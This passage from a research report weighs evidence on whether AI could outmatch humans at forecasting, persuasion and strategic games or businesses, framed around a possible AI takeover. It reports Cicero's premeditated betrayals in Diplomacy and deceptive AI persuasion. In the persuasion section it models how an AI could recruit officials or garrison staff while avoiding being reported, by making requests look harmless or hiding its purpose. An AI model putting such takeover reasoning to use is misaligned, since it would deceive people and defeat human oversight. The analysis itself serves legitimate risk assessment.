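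That still leaves open how much forecasts can improve. An average score of 0.12 could reflect the best possible forecasts on hard questions or mediocre forecasts on easy ones. The limit on accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. The date of a surprise attack may look random to an analyst, but not to the general who ordered it. An AI system that handled the general's correspondence could forecast the attack very well without being more intelligent than the analyst.

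### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Randomness isn't the only obstacle. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos would limit the foresight of even an arbitrarily intelligent system. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is $\delta_0$, it becomes $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, $\Delta$. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

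$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Because of the logarithm, better measurement has sharply diminishing returns. If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day, and a thousandfold gain in precision extends the horizon by about 20 days. The next thousandfold gain adds only another 20. According to Heninger and Johnson, weather simulations are less accurate after about ten days than historical averages for the same place.

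Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. For example, nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January. They add that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably too. They think a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but it could never recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

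Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for, say, a coalition government, so it is unclear how far this applies to politics. One finding suggests that errors grow much more slowly there than in the atmosphere. Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied *superforecasters*, people who consistently make some of the most accurate predictions. According to the *Hindustan Times* (2026) summary of their 2015 paper, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors doubled every two days, those extra 240 days would require halving the initial error 120 times, which no forecaster could do, however talented. Skill has therefore extended foresight in human affairs much further than the weather example would suggest, at least up to the level of the best people.

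Barak and Edelman gave unpredictability as one reason why AI would gain little from long-range strategy. But an agent that keeps observing and correcting needs much less foresight than one that sticks to a single plan. Sailors, for example, crossed oceans by correcting their course long before anyone could forecast a storm. Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that an agent can tolerate an error eight times as large as its measurement error. A fixed plan would fail after six days, but an agent that takes a new measurement and adjusts its course at least every six days can keep going indefinitely.

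An agent can correct an error only if it notices the error in time and can still do something about it, and some moves, such as an open attempt to seize power, can't be taken back. Its opponents also observe and correct their own errors. The ability to correct errors therefore makes distant forecasts less important but quick reactions more important, and AI systems clearly react faster than committees.

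### How AI has done against human forecasters

Early claims that AI had matched the best forecasters relied mostly on *backtesting*, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. The answer can leak in through the model's training data or a search engine that returns an article from after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, cautions against claims of parity based on backtesting and recommends using questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

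Until recently, AI trailed the best human forecasters on live questions. Lu (2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from Metaculus and found that their Brier scores seemed better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts. Metaculus has also run a series of tournaments between a team of the best AI forecasting systems, or bots, and a team of its professional forecasters. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

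| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

For a year the bots showed no clear progress, and then they almost caught up with the professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, the professional team did better on 64% of the 99 questions used to compare the teams, but Metaculus reports that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still had a higher total than every bot.

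The Forecasting Research Institute runs another live test, ForecastBench, made up of yes-or-no questions. Some are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The others are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. ForecastBench uses Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each forecaster's questions.

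In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference. AI had caught up on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because those questions reward looking up a lot of data. But Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which depend more on judgement.

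A high p-value means the data don't show which of two forecasters is better, not that they are equally good. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that the Forecasting Research Institute last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024, so the superforecasters and the latest AI systems haven't answered the same questions, and the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. People also have better tools than they had in 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, by now a very old model, made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

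People and AI systems answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that lasts about four months. Recent questions included how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The entrants whose forecasts are closest to the truth for the longest time get the most points. In the spring of 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that, during the summer contest, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a bot winning it at 15%. An AI system won on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the *Hindustan Times* that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

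The Cup is easier to understand than ForecastBench, but it's weaker evidence. It has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect. Alexander found only two of the spring's ten best humans in the top ten partway through the summer, and an entry from Preseen had dropped to fortieth. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best in the world. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in the newsletter Telling the Future that the Cup is more like an exhibition match than a strict head-to-head test.

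Together, these results support the claim that AI matches the best people at forecasting, but not that it beats them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, counts this among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will, which is premature. We would expect a tie if both AI and people were close to the limit of how accurately anyone can forecast, but we would also see one, briefly, if AI were in the process of overtaking people.

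### Picking winners among 30 ventures

Business strategy depends on a narrower kind of forecast, about which projects will succeed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. Every project had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered all the predictions before fundraising closed.

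GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out the money raised so far. About twenty language models then compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The researchers turned each model's 870 comparisons into a ranking. They also had 346 people with management experience make three comparisons each, and combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

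The table shows how well each ranking matched the money the projects eventually raised. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Csaszar and colleagues say the best investor got about 60% of pairs right, but a correlation of 0.45 fits the higher figure better.

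The gap between the best model and the best investor is large, but the study is small, and the difference has a p-value of 0.063, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The comparison also favours the models, because it takes the best of about twenty models but the best of only three people. Those three were students or recent graduates, not famous venture capitalists.

The managers also did much better at something that matters more to an investor, finding the few projects that raised most of the money. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, in the same range as the better models. The best investor's top five raised only 50%. The managers had spotted the successes but had confused mediocre projects with bad ones.

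When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best model's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person who reviews a more accurate machine's forecasts may mostly add errors. The people and models made their rankings separately, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if an investor could question the model's reasoning and correct a particular mistake.

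It is still awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with people who have AI to help them. They accept that a chess player with this help can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they regard chess as unusual. If people choosing investments can also hardly do better than defer to AI, firms have one more reason to let an AI adviser decide.

The results also give some evidence on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to forecasting. Among the models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many fields, accounted for 32% of the variation in forecasting accuracy. Scores on a programming test accounted for only 9%, and Anthropic's models forecast less accurately than most of the others despite strong results on most benchmarks. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that getting better at programming does little for forecasting judgement.

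### Skill, speed and diligence

AI may have caught up with people by doing more research rather than by having better judgement. *Telling the Future* argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, because models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But its author now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe, since people often use it when proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

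AI forecasts cost far less than human ones. When Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the number of colds would halve by 2040, it cited 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the *Hindustan Times*.

An AI that forecasts no more accurately than the best people can still gain power through speed and diligence. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that one of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Nobody could have researched so many bets by hand. But the founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and others were using similar ones. This kind of advantage shrinks as its owner exploits it and as rivals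 get the same tools. It also comes from making many small decisions slightly better than other people do. A bid for control of a country might depend on a single judgement about whether the army would stay loyal, and forecasting ten thousand other questions would not make that judgement more accurate.

### The forecasts a strategist needs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasters who watch events from outside. A strategist has to predict what will happen if she acts, which is a different kind of forecast. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports what researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told him about the remaining gaps.

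A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another occurs. About a year before Alexander's post, the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of an average intelligent person. They were preparing a new test.

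Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a strategist, because it doesn't separate causes from coincidences. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. Suppose that the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the vote, and that the winner has no effect on it at all. A weak economy gives the opposition an 80% chance of winning and leads to a recession 60% of the time. A strong one gives the opposition a 40% chance and leads to a recession 20% of the time. The probability of a recession if the opposition wins is then

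$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 47\%$$

If the opposition loses, the same calculation gives 30%. Both forecasts are correct, but keeping the opposition out would do nothing to prevent a recession.

A *causal forecast* gives the effect of the action itself. A forecaster can approximate one by taking every combination of background facts, such as the state of the economy and whether the country is at war, and comparing forecasts with and without the action. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for AI. At least one company does something similar, though no study shows how well it works. The method also requires the forecaster to have thought of the right facts.

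Real events happen only once, so researchers can't see what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the decision's true effect. They can also compare AI's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts of the same games. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the gaps between the three kinds of forecast might be similar in both.

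Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test, because researchers would have to wait decades for the results. The Cup covers four months. Alexander knows of one study of forecasts over 25 years, and all its forecasters were human. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI startup Mantic, told the *Hindustan Times* that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that span years, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. The ideal experiment would ask a model that knew nothing of recent history to forecast it. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that asking a current model to pretend it doesn't know that history is no substitute.

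Unprecedented events are also hard to predict because good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust a little. According to Alexander, this method has led both people and AI to underestimate AI progress every year. An AI trying to take control from humanity would also be doing something unprecedented, so it could not rely on the method that has let AI match the best human forecasters.

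### Will AI stop at the human level?

Alexander proposes a test of whether people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. AI forecasters have been improving quickly, so within a year or two their accuracy should either level off at or slightly above that of the best people, or rise far beyond it. He thinks the second outcome is about 70% likely.

He also tries to estimate how much room there is for improvement. His scale is based on Metaculus scores and sets GPT-4 at 0, professional forecasters at 35, the best human team at 40 to 50, and perfect foresight at 100. He makes three guesses about the highest score AI could reach, each based on a past improvement. To show what the scores mean, he imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%, and calculates the average probability the AI would assign to it.

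| Assumed room above the best people | Highest score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As much as prediction markets gained over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| As much as the best human team gained over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As much, relative to differences among experts, as in chess | 85 | 62% |

Alexander describes these as napkin calculations, and some of the inputs are guesses. The gains are also larger than they look. A well-calibrated forecaster doesn't know which events will happen, so to assign an average probability of 54% to the ones that do, it must often give forecasts well away from the market's 50%. If it gave half the events a 64% chance and the other half 36%, and those odds were right, it would average almost exactly 54% on the events that happened. It would also pick the correct side 64% of the time on questions the market put at 50%.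 By the same reasoning, an average of 62% means picking the correct side about three times in four. That would be a formidable advantage in a long contest with many decisions.

Reeves expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next few years and then have little room to improve. But he denies that this would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will stay close to human performance in most important work. He expects AI to surpass people by a wide margin at most other things, and compares a plateau in forecasting to AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. If he is right, an AI system would have to dominate humans by means that need little foresight, such as better technology.

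If AI clearly outperformed people who had the same information and good AI tools, that would refute the claim that humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because it might mean either that the remaining error is irreducible or that systems trained on human writing have inherited human blind spots. To tell which, researchers could test whether systems built in very different ways all stop at the same score, and whether they still stop there when given information no human forecaster has had.

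## Can AI persuade people better than the best human persuaders?

Even if AI systems forecast no better than people, they might talk people into helping them. Most routes to domination depend on officials, engineers, soldiers or others who could refuse. Bostrom includes social manipulation in his list of superpowers. Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with persuasion. They compare it to trying to convince a dog to give up a bone, or a child to give up a toy.

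The dog is a poor comparison because it can't follow an argument. People can, so a persuader has many more ways to influence them, including false evidence. But a child understands language and still keeps the toy because she wants it. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't out-persuade trained humans covers only cases like hers, where people would be acting against their own interests if they were persuaded. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they criticize earlier tests for measuring only whether participants believed a claim or would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

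Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right even if AI is much better than people at changing opinions when the listener has little to lose. Most experiments have tested opinions of this kind.

### Changing opinions

Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared much newer models with several groups of human persuaders. In the parts of the study about opinions, 4,055 people held about 16,000 conversations. They rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

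The human persuaders had a financial incentive to do well, since the best four in each expert group won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

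| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in listeners' agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted agreement by about 13 points. Among listeners who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

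No individual persuader clearly matched AI's average. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The method pulls individual estimates toward the group average, so it could understate an exceptional persuader's score, but an analysis without this adjustment found no more high scorers than chance would produce. Politicians, negotiators and experienced salespeople didn't take part, so the best human persuaders may still be better than AI.

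### Why AI was more persuasive

Speed explains much of the difference. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's speed helps because it lets a model fit in more factual claims. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups of people and AI models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Slowing AI down also lowered its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching the listener something almost twice as much as it lowered its ratings for making the listener feel understood.

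The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length, but was only about as persuasive. The debaters apparently chose their claims better or did something else that worked.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that compared other possible sources of persuasiveness. It involved 76,977 British participants and 19 models, but no human persuaders. The models tried to change participants' opinions on 707 political issues, with one issue per participant. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

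Model size mattered only moderately. A tenfold increase in the computation used for training added about 1.6 points. Earlier work by Hackenburg and others on single messages found diminishing returns to size, though size may matter more in conversation. But two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. They were thought to be the same size, but the later stages of their training were different.

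The researchers also trained models to persuade. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they built a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models. Training models to imitate successful conversations brought no detectable gain.

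Tailoring arguments to each listener's personality and beliefs, which many people worry AI will do, added less than half a point on average. This was true even when models knew the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and facts such as their age and party. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which made models 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own experiences as skilled canvassers do, made models less persuasive than the plain instruction did.

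### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the 2025 experiment, 81% of all AI claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model that makes many claims quickly probably just makes more mistakes. In the later comparison with debaters and canvassers, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

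In that comparison, listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A persuader therefore risks little by making a false claim in a single conversation with a stranger. The risk could be much greater in a relationship of several months, because the listener has time to check.

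### Does this support the continuity view?

The results on opinions are good evidence for the continuity view. Language models are already very good at recalling relevant facts and quickly writing clear text about them, and those skills were enough to beat world-class debaters. Nothing in the experiments suggests that AI needed an unusual understanding of the person it was talking to.

Developers can also train models directly for this kind of persuasion, because they can check whether it worked by asking for the listener's opinion a minute later. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments from records of people persuading one another and found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

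However, models don't reliably become more persuasive as their other abilities improve. In the 2025 experiment, larger commercial models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 did worse than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, although both were probably much larger. This fits Epoch's contingent world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately.

It is also unclear whether the same skills would get people to act. A power-seeking AI would need some people to do so, and the evidence on actions is different.

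### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 participants, a conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The researchers again included no human persuaders for comparison.

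Telling AI models to give facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It increased signing by 16.2 points, while letting the model choose freely among all the strategies increased it by 23.7. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause, but mostly increased signing among people who did.

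AI had less success when the action took more effort. Participants could click up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation behind the petition, at 3p a click. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and this difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

In one part of the comparison with canvassers, people received a £1 bonus, talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of the bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and Claude by 21p.

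This result against professionals is striking, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already objected to a test with £20. Many canvassers are also unused to text chat and to sums as small as £1. Between 2016 and 2023 the firm raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Persuading someone to give £36 of their own money might require more trust than persuading them to give part of a bonus they received a few minutes earlier.

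*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. On some questions, a persuader tried to steer them to the wrong answer. The human persuaders were ordinary people who earned money when they succeeded. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of answers right. On questions where the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62% with human persuaders and 55% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

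Claude cost people money only by deceiving them about which answer would pay, so none of them knowingly gave it up. Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify whether such cases count. A guard who would never knowingly let in a burglar may let in someone he believes is there to fix the boiler. Similarly, an AI that is good at deception might get people to act against their interests without having to persuade them to do so knowingly.

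The advantage varied by model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people followed the AI's suggestions about as often overall as they had followed human persuaders' suggestions, although DeepSeek was still better than the humans at misleading them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience. If AI wins only because it types faster, they could call that a minor human weakness. The speed would still be an advantage in a struggle for power, but humans could share it by using AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that the debaters and canvassers couldn't use AI-written text. Outside the laboratory, a campaigner could send an AI system's drafts and would probably be about as persuasive as the system itself.

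### How long does the effect last?

One month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiment, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions. In the later study, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation four and a half months later.

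Some effect remained after ten months, which suggests that participants hadn't merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, though two points is a small effect. A temporary change in opinion could decide a referendum held the next day, but lasting control would require people to stay loyal, so an AI would need to keep talking to them.

The quiz gives some reason to doubt that AI's advantage would survive repeated contact. On the first question, people followed Claude's suggestion about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human's. The lead shrank by about a point with each question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth. Almost all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants confidently rejected one of these false arguments, they followed 60.5% of Claude's suggestions instead of 72.6%. Participants who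 did the same with a human persuader became hardly any more sceptical. Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount an AI that had proved unreliable.

A ten-question quiz is a poor test of persuasion within a relationship that lasts for months. An AI could give good advice for a year and lie only once, when it mattered. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some may come to trust them more than they would trust any stranger in these experiments. But the human persuaders were strangers too, whereas an AI trying to turn an official against her colleagues would have to compete with people she had known for years.

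A persuasive AI would also have to compete with other persuaders. Every participant in these experiments heard from only one side, but in a political campaign the other side replies. If both sides use equally capable AI, their efforts may largely cancel out. Influence would then depend more on control of the models than on skill at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could pass to whoever builds the models, because the builder decides which positions the models will argue for.

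Getting people to listen may be harder than persuading them. The participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. A typical conversation about opinions lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot that contacted them uninvited.

### Winning over one particular person

An average persuasive effect is most useful when it doesn't matter which people are persuaded. A campaign losing an election by 51% to 49% needs to change the minds of only slightly more than one voter in a hundred, whoever they are. Voters who find its messages irritating can't stop it from contacting others.

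Someone trying to seize power often needs a few particular people, such as those who can shut down a data centre or command a garrison. These people are trained to be suspicious, have a lot to lose, and can raise the alarm. Suppose that an AI approaches such people one at a time. Each has a probability $c$ of agreeing to help and a probability $r$ of reporting the approach, and otherwise refuses and says nothing. If there are enough people to approach, the chance of recruiting $k$ helpers before anyone reports it is

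$$\left(\frac{c}{c+r}\right)^k$$

The table uses invented probabilities to show how this works.

| Chance of helping | Chance of reporting | Recruits one in time | Recruits three in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 6% | 10% | 38% | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 30% |

Tripling the chance that a person agrees helps a good deal, but making the request look so harmless that almost nobody reports it helps far more. None of the experiments measured how often people would report an attempt to recruit them, or how often they would agree to anything dangerous. We can't infer either rate from a 13-point change in the average opinion of survey participants.

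An AI might also get people's cooperation without changing their minds. With enough money, it could hire them for jobs that looked ordinary. This would depend more on its resources and on keeping its purpose hidden than on its skill in argument.

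## How does AI perform against opponents and in long-running ventures?

Anyone trying to take over a country would have to combine forecasting, persuasion and planning for months or years while other people tried to stop them. Researchers can't stage such a contest, so the closest available tests of strategic competence have AI models play games against opponents or run a business for a long time. In these tests, other participants respond to what the model does and hide what they know, mistakes accumulate, and nobody marks each step as right or wrong.

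Games and businesses still end with a score, and researchers can run most of them again. Success at them would therefore show that models can acquire strategic skill when they can practice, but it would be weaker evidence of how they would do in a struggle that happens only once.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Players need allies to make progress, but the rules don't force anyone to keep a promise.

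Meta's program Cicero reached a human level at this game in 2022. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Its planning module predicted what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves accordingly. A language model, tiny by current standards, then wrote messages that fitted the plan.

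Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy rather than better communication (cited in Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy*). This fits the difference view, since Cicero's specialised planner contributed more to its wins than its fluent language did. Cicero also betrayed its allies, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the premeditated betrayals as *strategic deception*, in which a system selects misleading output because it serves a goal.

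General models had no such planner, and they did badly at first. *SPIN-Bench* reported in March 2025 that only three of the models it tested, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could finish a minimal single-player version of Diplomacy. Models also struggled with much simpler games. Playing tic-tac-toe against a program that never loses, o1 drew 70% of its games and GPT-4o drew none.

Five months later, Duffy and colleagues got much smaller models through complete games, largely by improving the harness. Their harness describes the board in text and lists every legal move, along with the enemies and valuable territories closest to each of the model's units. It also keeps a private diary for the model. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. A player's score was the year it survived to, plus the number of supply centres (territories that support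 armies) it held, plus a bonus for winning early.

Larger models generally did better. Diplomacy scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Voters' judgments of general quality therefore account for about 42% of the variation in scores. Some of the rest is luck, because the results of individual games vary a lot. This is decent evidence that strategic play improves along with other abilities, but beating six copies of a weak model doesn't show how any of these models would do against experienced people.

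Instructions also mattered a great deal. Small models tended to leave their units in place, which doesn't win games. When Duffy and colleagues forcefully told Devstral-Small to attack, it won nine games out of ten as France instead of three. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so it already had the tactical skill to win those games. It had lacked a sensible overall approach, which humans supplied. A supporter of the difference view could reasonably say that choosing the approach is the most important part of strategy.

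The two best players, o3 and Kimi-K2, scored almost the same with negotiation allowed. When the researchers turned negotiation off, o3 did better by 3.1 points, roughly three extra supply centres. It had stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspect this made it reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, skill at making allies partly got in the way of winning, at least for a model that tended to honour its agreements.

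### Bluffing, hidden roles and crises

Poker, in which players bet on cards their opponents can't see, tests some of the skills that Diplomacy combines. The specialised programs Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019) beat leading professionals, and they bluffed well without any insight into their opponents' psychology. They had calculated how often a bluff pays, mostly by playing against themselves. So some abilities that look like psychological skill can come from calculation, although neither program could do anything except play poker.

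In social deduction games such as Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. AvalonBench, a test based on a similar game, covers deception and negotiation but, as Duffy and colleagues note, lacks Diplomacy's long play and changing coalitions. They also cite a 2024 comparison across several strategy games in which no model matched humans and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play. Those models are now far out of date.

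In crisis war games, players run governments during a confrontation and choose whether to negotiate, threaten or attack. These games are closer in subject to a struggle for power, but they often have no agreed winner, so they may show more about how readily a model escalates than about whether it can outwit an opponent.

### A year with a vending machine

Businesses provide a clearer measure of success. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and tells it to make as much money as it can in a year. The model looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, moves stock to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

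The table combines results from that leaderboard, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on newer models. Each figure from Andon Labs is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Money after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
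| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

Andon Labs began this work to find out when AI could acquire resources on its own. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra made about $15,000 and cost $810 to run, so its earnings would have paid for its computing many times over.

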